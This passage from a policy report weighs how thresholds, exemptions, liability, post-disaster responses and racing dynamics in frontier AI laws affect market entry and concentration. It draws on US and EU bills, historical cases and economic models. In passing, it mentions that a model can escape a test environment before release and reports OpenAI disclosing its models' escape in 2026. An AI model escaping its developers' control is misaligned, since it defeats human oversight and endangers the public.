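The index rises by about 1,430 points at home but only about 110 worldwide. If stricter rules also delayed the leaders' releases, and foreign models gained another 10 percent of the market abroad as a result, the worldwide rise would almost disappear, but home customers would still pay the higher prices. Amodei wrote that mandatory tests would have to be global and include China to be effective. Under such an agreement, developers could not escape the rules by moving, and any firms the tests shut out would disappear from the world market as well as the American one.

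## How thresholds, exemptions and other terms change who is shut out

Legislators can spare challengers most of the cost of complying with a safety law by exempting them. They usually do this with a threshold, a level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule applies. AI laws generally use the computing power used to train a model to determine whether it is covered, and the developer's size to determine how much the developer must do.

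The American figures below come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The European rule is in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers with extra duties | Who can change the thresholds |
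|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | An Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upward |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2027 |
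| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵, or chosen by the Commission | No size test | The Commission |

The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds are lower than they look because they apply to totals over the previous 36 months. A developer counts as large if it has averaged about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending over that period. All three American texts also count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small lab that a giant company controls can't use the exemption.

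### Duties for a leader, a challenger and a startup

Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report any critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. A large developer's extra duties include the yearly audit, a registration fee and a summary every three months of the risks from its internal use of its models. For a very large developer, an independent verification organization (IVO) would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to respond to each set of recommended fixes.

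The table applies these rules to four imaginary companies whose yearly figures have been steady for three years. The first three have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the fourth, a startup, has used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | FRONTIER Act | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $50 billion | $50 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |
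| Challenger with no product yet | None | $1 billion | Model and incident reports | Model and incident reports | All duties |
| Challenger with a product | $200 million | $1 billion | Adds framework, audit and fee | Model and incident reports | All duties |
| Startup | $20 million | $100 million | None | None | All duties |

In the United States, a well-funded challenger with no product to sell faces light regulation. The FRONTIER Act's size tests require both revenue and spending, whereas Anthropic's June proposal would have covered a company based on spending alone. New York's original law would also have covered this challenger, because it applied to any developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to JD Supra. The state later replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE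 Act*. Revenue tests make it easier for new companies to enter the market, but they also exempt a company with a billion-dollar model and no customers from audits, even though a model can escape from a test environment before anyone buys it.

One term of the FRONTIER Act favors incumbents. Companies that are already large when the bill passes would have a year to publish a framework, arrange an audit and hire an IVO, while a company that became large later would have 90 days. Giving latecomers a year too would reduce safety somewhat, because a fast-growing company would go unaudited for nine more months, but the bill already allows incumbents that long.

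Most startups build on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law does not treat companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models as frontier developers. California counts only the computing power a developer itself has used or intends to use, so a startup can adapt a huge open-weight model without becoming a frontier developer. The July FRONTIER text is less clear, because it includes the original training run in a model's total and doesn't explicitly exclude a company that only fine-tuned the model. If regulators read it broadly, small companies that adapt open models would have to publish reports and could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations.

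### Firms just below a threshold

An exemption creates a cost of its own, because a firm that grows past the threshold takes on all the new duties at once. Suppose a license costs $50 million a year and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales needs another $200 million in sales to pay for the license:

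50 / 0.25 = 200

It would therefore make more profit at $499 million in revenue than at any level between $500 million and almost $700 million.

French labor law shows how firms respond to this kind of jump. A firm with 50 or more employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Unusually many French firms have just under 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) found that the share of firms that innovate also drops sharply just below the threshold.

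Firms with 49 employees might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the rules, so Aghion and his colleagues also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They had less reason to develop a better product if selling more of it would bring them under the rules.

Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the national effect. The rules worked like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.4 percent, enough to lower a growth rate of 2 percent a year to 1.9 percent. Consumers lost the equivalent of at least 2.2 percent of consumption. About four-fifths of the loss came from less innovation per firm, and the rest from lower entry and a shift toward smaller firms. These totals depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less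 certain than the drop in innovation among firms with close to 50 employees.

An AI developer would probably not hold down its revenue in the same way. A developer that doubles its revenue every year gets from $500 million to $700 million in about six months, while a firm growing by 5 percent a year takes nearly seven years and may well decide that the effort isn't worthwhile. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is even less likely to discourage sales, since a company that has spent $1 billion in three years can't survive on $17 million a year.

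The French threshold also deterred only small improvements. Firms that did innovate tended to aim for breakthroughs, because a breakthrough could help them grow far enough past 50 employees to justify the cost of complying with the rules. A challenger trying to overtake OpenAI resembles those firms, while a company that copies the leaders' methods a few months later and undercuts their prices is more like the French firms that were deterred.

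Developers are more likely to stay just below a threshold for computing power. A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations probably produces nearly as good a model as one of 10²⁶, and a developer can make up the difference with better methods. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that developers could also exploit disputes over what to count, such as the computing used to produce artificial training data or to restart a failed run. Regulators would then have to investigate training practices, which would add compliance costs without making anyone safer.

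### When training gets cheaper

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations currently exempts companies without a lot of money. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so about 7,900 of them would take a year to complete a training run that size. OpenAI paid $16,000 a year for capacity equivalent to one such chip in 2025. At that price, the run costs about $130 million, not counting experiments and salaries. The European threshold is a tenth as high, so reaching it costs about $13 million.

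If the price of each operation falls by 30 percent a year, a run of 10²⁶ operations will cost about $22 million in five years. Many companies that can't afford such a run today will then come under the law. Ball (2025) warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold for models would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply. California's and New York's revenue tests would protect those firms from the heaviest duties, but the EU has no such test.

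Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let a developer build a more capable model with fewer operations. If a given ability needs half as much computing each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the American laws will no longer cover it. Ball put the improvement at around 400 percent a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought its training almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047, which was also 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore come to include harmless models from small companies and leave out dangerous ones.

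Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to exceed the existing threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. A recital of the AI Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya calls for adjusting the threshold to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so the recital gives little guidance on which way to move it. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases, which would protect small developers as hardware prices fall but give officials no way to respond to a dangerous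 model that took little computing.

Thresholds could instead depend on tests of what a model can do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, considered this promising for safety rules, though they noted that developers can estimate a model's computing before training but learn its test results only afterward. A challenger's investors would therefore have to commit money without knowing which rules the model would face. Ball and Ramakrishnan added that developers might avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding them brought more regulation.

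Bommasani and colleagues suggested that computing power works best as a first filter to pick out developers that may need closer attention. A challenger whose model passed a short test could skip the longer review. This would reduce the cost of entry, but safety would depend heavily on the quality of that test. Bommasani and colleagues also warned against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because small organizations like DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

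### The 2008 toy safety law

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which the US Congress passed in August 2008, had no exemption for small producers. Congress was responding to recalls in 2007, when Mattel, the country's largest toy company, recalled about two million toys because of lead paint and other companies had recalls of their own. The act led to a limit of 100 parts per million on lead in any accessible part of a product for children aged 12 and under. It also required makers to have children's products tested by outside laboratories.

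The testing requirement applied to people who carved wooden animals at home as well as to Mattel. A set of tests that costs $500 adds half a cent to each toy in a run of 100,000 and $5 to each toy in a run of 100. Small makers also tend to sell many designs in small quantities, and each design could need its own tests. Toymakers and shops formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to ask for relief. Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, stopped selling in the United States at the end of 2008 and blamed the cost of testing.

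Large companies had another way to comply. The law allowed the Consumer Product Safety Commission to approve a manufacturer's own laboratory if it had protections against pressure from the rest of the company. In 2009 the commission approved several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law. Mattel could then test its own toys, while small competitors that had done nothing wrong had to pay outside laboratories.

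Congress relaxed the law in August 2011 by directing the commission to find cheaper ways for small makers to show that their products were safe, or to exempt them from some outside tests. To qualify, a maker could have no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products and make no more than 7,500 units of the product in question. These makers still had to meet the same safety limits and still needed outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts that could choke a child.

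The toy law is better evidence of an unfair burden than of entrenchment. The commission had postponed much of the testing requirement until the end of 2011, so many small makers never paid its full cost, and home workshops were unlikely to take much of Mattel's business anyway. The relief stopped at $1 million in revenue, so medium-sized toy companies, which were the most likely to become serious competitors, still had to pay for every test.

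The design of the relief could still work for AI. Small makers had to meet the same limits as everyone else but could prove it more cheaply. For AI, regulators would hold every frontier developer to the same standard and give smaller ones a cheaper way to prove that they meet it. Mattel's laboratories show the risk of accepting in-house testing. A leading developer already has large evaluation teams, so if regulators accepted its own results, only challengers without such teams would pay for outside evaluators.

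### Other terms that affect entry

Public funding for evaluations would do the most for challengers with little money. In the earlier example, a newcomer with a $500 million product faced an expected loss of $32 million when a license cost $50 million a year. If the government paid the $20 million a year that goes to outside evaluators, the newcomer would expect to gain about $40 million and could enter.

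Evaluating ten developers this way would cost $200 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress could collect the money from the largest companies in proportion to their sales. The FRONTIER Act and New York's law already make large developers pay for parts of their own supervision. Evaluators would probably also be stricter if they didn't depend on the developers they evaluate for payment. But if Congress provided too little money, developers would have to wait for a free test, and the delay can hurt a challenger more than paying for the test would have.

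A deadline for the regulator's decision limits the wait, but its effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. A shortage of staff keeps challengers out if a missed deadline counts as refusal, and lets untested models through if it counts as approval. Officials may also restart the review period by asking for more information, as they did under the 1938 drug law.

Congress could grant automatic approval only to models that are no more capable than those already on sale, much as the FDA clears medical devices equivalent to existing ones. That would help challengers most, since they are usually trying to match the leaders. But such a model can still have weaker safeguards, so the regulator would have to check its safeguards in time.

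An expiry date would give Congress a chance to remove terms that had kept challengers out. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, though its emergency orders do expire. But a law that lapsed after several years without a major incident might leave the country unprotected before a more dangerous model appeared. Congress could reduce that risk by letting only the costly testing requirements expire and making incident reports and emergency powers permanent, though the companies that gained from the tests would still lobby to renew them.

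#### Open-weight models

A safe harbor is a promise that a developer who takes certain steps won't be punished for what happens afterward. Developers of open-weight models can't meet some conditions, such as monitoring every user, so a safe harbor could instead require them to pass a strict test before release. The tester would judge the model with its safeguards removed. Once the model passed, its developer would not be responsible for changes other people made to it.

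The FRONTIER Act has no such safe harbor, and publishing the weights of an existing model could count as a change that requires a new report. A safe harbor would keep open models in the market and so limit what the leading developers can charge. The safety risk is that nobody can recall the weights if the test misses something. In April 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but said that this could change. By the autumn of 2026, Chinese open models could build complete cyberattacks, so the test would need to be much stricter than anyone would have asked for in April 2025.

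#### Competing private regulators

Ball proposed that the government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers and compete on cost and methods. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models. A challenger that found one certifier slow could go to another, so it would suffer less if officials at any single agency knew the leading companies better.

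The protection from lawsuits that comes with certification would probably be worth more to the leaders, though, because a startup may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. If a startup has $50 million and its model causes $1 billion of damage, it can lose only the $50 million, while a leading developer could have to pay the full amount. Customers might also come to expect a certificate that the startup had little other reason to buy.

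Private regulators might also win business by being lenient, though Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can lose its license over a poorly controlled model unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which should attract more of them and lower prices but gives them one less reason to be careful. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. If there were only two or three, developers might have to wait for an assessment even with no government backlog.

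### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of the problems with thresholds by regulating companies rather than individual models, an approach the United States already uses for many banks. For example, the rules might apply to a company once it spends $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Its duties would then cover all its work, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by employees.

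Regulating companies instead of individual models has advantages for safety, since several small models working together can be as dangerous as one large model, and a company can cause harm by losing a secret that isn't part of any model. It could also reduce delay. The company could report on its tests at regular intervals and before major decisions, and nobody would have to decide whether each update counted as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough spending trigger would spare startups and reduce the pressure toward concentration. A developer might try to stay below the trigger by splitting its spending among several companies, but courts can already treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be easy to spot.

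They were more worried that the rule would cover too few companies. If dangerous abilities spread, developers well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon while spending far less than $1 billion. California's legislators recognized the same problem in SB 53, finding in AGORA's copy of the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

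Entry and safety conflict most when a company finds a way to build a frontier model for $500 million. A $1 billion spending threshold would exempt the company, which would protect competition but leave one of the world's most capable models unsupervised. Requiring a publicly funded test of the model would avoid most of that conflict. The company would still have to wait for the result and secure its model against theft, and that security may cost a small developer as much as a large one.

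## When the aftermath of a disaster hurts the largest firms

A disaster can damage the largest companies before any safety law takes effect. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and a government may break up, take over or halt the companies it blames. The largest companies could then end up weaker even if the law's thresholds and exemptions favor them. All of this has happened before, but in most cases the disaster ruined one company or shrank a whole industry without making the industry less concentrated.

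The table shows how different kinds of damage would change the HHI of the five leading American developers, calculated from their computing power in December 2025. It assumes that when OpenAI loses capacity to the other four, they divide it in proportion to their size.

| What happens | Largest share (%) | HHI | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 2,220 | 100 |
| OpenAI loses a quarter of its capacity to the other four | 28.4 | 2,160 | 100 |
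| OpenAI loses half of its capacity to the other four | 31.0 | 2,230 | 100 |
| OpenAI closes and the other four take its chips | 36.1 | 2,750 | 100 |
| OpenAI closes and one new company takes its chips | 28.4 | 2,220 | 100 |
| All five lose a fifth of their capacity to one new company | 22.8 | 1,820 | 100 |
| All five lose half of their capacity and nobody replaces it | 28.4 | 2,220 | 50 |

Moderate damage to the leading firm barely changes the concentration index, and if that firm closes, the index can rise by more than 500 points. The market becomes much less concentrated in only one of these outcomes, when all five firms lose market share to a newcomer.

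### Lost customers

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States when its client Enron collapsed at the end of 2001. In March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice over the destruction of Enron documents. Many clients and staff left, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but the firm had lost its business long before then.

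GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) tracked 1,085 public companies that left Andersen between October 2001 and December 2002. About 87 percent hired one of the four remaining large firms. Among clients with more than $5 billion in assets, only one chose a smaller auditor. The four largest firms' share of the public company audit market, measured by clients' sales, rose from 71 percent in 1997 to 99 percent in 2002, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration reached 2,566. A merger between two large firms in 1998 caused part of the increase. Going from five equal firms to four raises the index from 2,000 to 2,500, which gives a rough idea of how much Andersen's exit contributed.

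Smaller accounting firms couldn't take advantage of Andersen's collapse. GAO found that the four largest firms had, on average, more than five times as many professional staff below partner level as the next three. Smaller firms also worried about lawsuits and insurance costs, and their partnership structure made it hard to raise outside money. In a survey, 130 of the 147 large companies that answered a question about smaller auditors wouldn't consider one. Five years later, 82 percent of large companies still thought they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO says four accounting firms is enough* (2008).

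More concentration didn't clearly make audits more expensive. GAO found no evidence that price competition had suffered, and in a simulation where clients chose auditors only on price, the four largest firms' combined market share was about the same as their actual share. But Andersen's largest competitors benefited most from its collapse.

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania hurt the whole nuclear industry. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost 30 years afterward. But orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975 and two in 1978, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and construction costs rose. The accident therefore can't explain most of the fall, although it probably made a recovery less likely.

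Utilities that already had reactors, or were far along in building them, kept much of their business. The number of operating American reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990 as utilities finished plants ordered earlier. The reactor makers did worse. Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the damaged reactor, never sold another to an American utility, and its competitors sold none for decades. Combustion Engineering, one of those competitors, later became part of Westinghouse. The reactor-building business became smaller and more concentrated.

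In May 1996, an airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The airline at fault, ValuJet, was a challenger that had grown from two aircraft to more than 50 in under three years by offering low fares, mostly in competition with Delta. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded ValuJet in June. In the trade magazine *Airline Business*, Jennings reported that other new airlines had also lost passengers and that investors had stopped funding startups. Reno Air postponed a share sale after five straight profitable quarters. The FAA was also expected to be stricter about maintenance by outside contractors. New airlines relied on contractors, while the major airlines had their own maintenance operations and larger fleets to spread the cost over.

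Aviation Strategy's *US new entrants mired in deep financial trouble* (1998) reported that applications to start new airlines had "virtually dried up" by early 1998. The article also cited higher fuel prices, fare wars and poor business plans, so the ValuJet crash was only one cause. The major airlines were booming, and Delta had started its own low-cost service. ValuJet bought a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name to escape ValuJet's reputation. The damage to new airlines lasted about three years. Aviation Strategy's *US new entrants are bouncing back* (1999) reported healthy profits at many of the survivors and several launches with strong financial backing.

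There was some reason to watch new airlines more closely, since GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) found that they had higher accident rates on average than established ones. But ValuJet's record accounted for much of the low-cost airlines' bad reputation. An FAA analysis written nine days before the crash, quoted in Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996), found that ValuJet dominated the accident data for low-cost airlines. Travelers still preferred established airlines when they had a choice, even though an American Airlines jet had hit a mountain in Colombia less than five months before the ValuJet crash, killing 159 people.

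Lost trust would weaken the leading AI developers as a group only if customers blamed all of them for one company's accident and found a good alternative elsewhere. Finding one should be easier than it was for Andersen's clients, because an auditor needs staff wherever its client operates, while a business can often switch AI models by changing some software. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But a business that left OpenAI after an accident might well choose Anthropic or Google over a company it had never heard of, much as Andersen's clients chose the other large auditors. And if a startup caused the accident, customers might avoid startups in general.

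The incidents of 2026 have not yet provided a real test of whether a disaster would hurt the largest firms. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the quarter when it disclosed its models' escape, according to the Straits Times. Customers might react very differently to an accident that killed people.

### Lawsuits and judgment-proof firms

A rich company has more to lose in court than a poor one. If a firm spends e on precautions, has a chance p(e) of an accident that does damage D, and owns assets A, it will choose e to minimize

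e + p(e) × min(D, A)

A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the damages it would owe. It has less reason to spend money on precautions, and it can do dangerous work more cheaply than a firm that would have to pay in full. The threat of lawsuits could therefore push dangerous work from large firms to small ones, which would make the market less concentrated but possibly more dangerous.

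Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, worked through an example in which a large firm can either do a dangerous job itself or hire a contractor. The job is worth 100 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. Good precautions cost 10 and leave a 1 percent chance of an accident that does 1,000 of damage. Poor precautions cost 2 and leave a 2 percent chance. A large firm that can pay the full damage earns more by taking good precautions:

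99 − 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 79

A contractor with only 500 in assets can pay about half the damage, so it does better with poor precautions:

98 − 2 − 0.02 × 500 = 86

The large firm and the contractor can split the extra 7, and the accident victims bear the unpaid damage. This arrangement stops working if a court may make the large firm pay what the contractor can't. The table shows the expected profit to be shared, assuming the large firm can't see how careful the contractor is.

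| Damage from an accident | Large firm does the job | Contractor, large firm never liable | Contractor, 60% chance that the large firm pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 86 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 69 | 86 | 68 |

Doubling the damage from an accident makes hiring a contractor more attractive to a large firm that is never liable for the contractor's accidents. But if the large firm has a 60 percent chance of having to pay whatever damages the contractor can't, the same increase makes keeping the job in-house slightly better. Whether heavier liability helps small firms therefore depends on how easily victims can collect from the companies that hire those firms.

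The best-known evidence that liability helps small firms comes from harms that take years to appear, such as cancer among workers exposed to chemicals. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. They concluded that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent. A small firm has a second advantage with such harms, because it can close before anyone gets sick and sues.

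*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) gives the example of Allied Chemical, which in 1973 handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a company run by two of its former employees. That company contaminated its plant and discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32. The paper also found signs, in data on chemical spills from 1987 to 1995, that firms in states with strict liability, where a polluter must pay even if it wasn't careless, were moving riskier work to smaller companies. This evidence is indirect because the paper had no data on individual firms' decisions.

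Oil shipping after the *Exxon Valdez* spill is a test case in which the damage was immediate and obvious. The tanker spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989, which cost Exxon more than $2 billion in cleanup and settlements. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 greatly raised shipowners' liability. It also phased in double hulls and left state liability laws in place, according to *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* (Price, 1991). Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on at least part of a polluter's liability. Industry groups predicted that the big oil companies would stop shipping oil themselves and leave the business to owners with old ships and few assets.

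Brooks compared this prediction with records of crude oil shipped by water between American ports. His "majors" are roughly the 20 largest oil companies.

| | 1989 | 1990 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil shipped (million tons) | 181.8 | 176.2 | 128.1 |
| Shipped by the majors (million tons) | 52.4 | 109.5 | 85.5 |
| Majors' share of shipments (%) | 28.8 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| Majors' share of the privately owned US tanker fleet (%) | 31 | 30 | 42 |

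The major oil companies took over much of the work of carrying oil instead of abandoning it. Courts could sometimes hold an oil company responsible for a carrier's spill, and some states also made the oil's owner liable. Brooks concluded that the majors had too much to lose to trust poorly funded carriers with their oil. In Britain, where the law had not changed, the majors' domestic shipments rose by only 12 percent in 1990 and then fell back.

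The timing of the American jump is odd, however. Congress didn't pass the law until August 1990, but the majors' share for that whole year more than doubled, while their share of the fleet didn't grow until 1992. The majors may have acted early by operating more chartered ships, or the figures may reflect a change in how companies reported shipments. The slower change in the fleet is easier to believe. Between 1990 and 1996 the majors' own capacity fell by about 12 percent, while independent owners' capacity fell by almost half. The majors therefore gained share of a business that was shrinking, partly because Alaska was sending less oil.

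Brooks's shipping figures leave out imports, which followed a different pattern. Jin and Kite-Powell (1999) noted that independent foreign tankers carried 70 percent of American oil imports. Worldwide, the major oil companies' share of tanker capacity fell from 13 percent in 1989 to 9 percent in 1997. Still, liability did not shift domestic trade to owners with too few assets to pay damages, as had been feared, and Exxon remained the largest American oil company.

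Liability can also leave an industry with fewer firms. According to the economics reference site Econlib, ten of the thirteen companies that made vaccines for five serious childhood diseases left the market because of rising liability costs. A newcomer with too few assets to pay a court judgment couldn't easily replace them, since making vaccines takes expensive facilities and government approval. In 1986 Congress protected the remaining companies by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, to compensate injured children.

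Training a frontier model is more like making vaccines than chartering an old ship, because a company that has raised billions of dollars for chips has enough assets to pay most claims against it. Very small companies are more likely to take over dangerous uses of AI, such as selling an automated hacking tool built on someone else's model. That would move some of the risk away from the largest developers but leave them in control of the strongest models.

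For lawsuits to weaken the leaders as a group, courts would have to hold developers responsible for a wide range of harm, and the damages would have to be enormous, since Anthropic alone held $131 billion. Congress would also have to not cap the damages, which it might do if a large claim threatened a company that the government relied on. If courts could make a developer pay for accidents caused by its business customers, the developer might do the risky work itself, as the oil companies did, or stop selling models for that work. Startups that build on those models would then lose business to the leaders.

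### Breakups, public ownership and halts

A government can also act against large firms directly. After thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, Congress passed a law in 1933 that made banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. J.P. Morgan, the most powerful bank in the country, kept its deposits, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley in 1935. The new firm handled about a quarter of public offerings in its first year, so the split had created another leading firm rather than a market of small ones.

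The breakup of the telephone company AT&T did more for competition, although it followed an antitrust lawsuit rather than a disaster. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, and its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent that year to just over half in 1995. Rivals such as MCI already had networks, and after the breakup the local companies had to connect their calls on equal terms. The government had filed the lawsuit in 1974, so a similar breakup would take much longer than public anger usually lasts after an accident.

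Dividing OpenAI's computing power between two equal companies would lower the HHI of the five leading developers from about 2,220 to 1,810. Each company would still have more computing power than SpaceXAI. Both could have copies of OpenAI's models, but they would have to split its researchers. The breakup would last only if both kept raising money and neither was allowed to merge with another leading developer. None of the main bills before Congress in late 2026 would order a breakup.

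After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan halted its nuclear reactors. In 2012 the government also took control of Tepco, the plant's owner and the country's largest power company, by investing 1 trillion yen in return for a majority of the votes. Under public ownership, Tepco remained the main electricity supplier in the Tokyo region.

The halt affected nearly all of Japan's large power companies. The country had 54 reactors before the accident, and the last one shut down in May 2012. Two restarted and ran for about a year, and then none ran until August 2015. The companies had to buy expensive imported fuel to replace the nuclear power. The government also opened the household electricity market to competition in 2016. New suppliers' share of electricity sales rose from a few percent at the time of the accident to about a fifth by 2021.

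This is good evidence against the entrenchment thesis, because a disaster contributed to reforms through which the leaders as a group lost a significant part of their market. But the shutdown alone didn't bring in competitors, who also needed access to the established companies' power lines and a law that let them sell to households. An equivalent for AI might guarantee challengers access to chips owned by the large cloud companies.

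If the American government took over a single AI developer, the number of competitors would stay the same. If it took over several and combined them, private shareholders would lose control, but advanced AI would be in fewer hands, whereas a breakup would spread it among more. For example, combining the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the HHI, a measure of market concentration, from about 2,220 to 3,320.

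Stopping the most capable models could help challengers more quickly. Even without a renewal, emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act could stop a model for 135 days, which is longer than the best open-weight model's 93-day lag in early December 2026. But stopping one company's model would also help the other leading developers, which are closer to the frontier than most challengers.

A general halt would hurt all the leaders if it covered the models they used internally as well as those they sold, and if challengers could keep improving their own models up to the same limit. Suppose challengers are four months behind and the halt lasts a year. If they kept improving at their previous rate, they could catch up in four months and match the leaders for the remaining eight. The leaders would still have more customers and chips, and could pull ahead again once the halt ended.

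## Whether fewer developers would take more care

Entrenchment could make AI safer, though people usually count it as a drawback of regulation. A company with few competitors may feel less need to hurry, and hurrying makes a company more likely to cut its tests short. If so, a licensing requirement that left only two or three frontier developers might reduce the danger even if its safety conditions were weak.

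### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a simple model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

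A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, but consider losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters, and if it is small, almost any team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all have chosen the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of es. The cost comes from the races it would have won anyway, a fraction 1/n of them, in which a disaster is now more likely by ε. Gain and cost balance when

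ε × es/μ = ε/n, or s = μ/(en)

Every team takes full precautions if μ/(ne) is at least 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ = 2 and e = 1, three teams each choose a safety level of 2/3, so a third of races end in disaster. Five teams each choose 2/5, so 60 percent of races end in disaster. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous and takes more risk.

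Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability (%) | Each team knows its own (%) | Everyone knows all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 3 | 1 | 33 | 50 | 53 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
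| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, going from five hostile teams to two lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Halving the hostility among the five teams lowers it nearly as much.

Fewer teams are not always safer, even in this model. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is at least en − e + 1, the risk is

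(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ)

With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, that is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. In this case, teams cut corners only if they know they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

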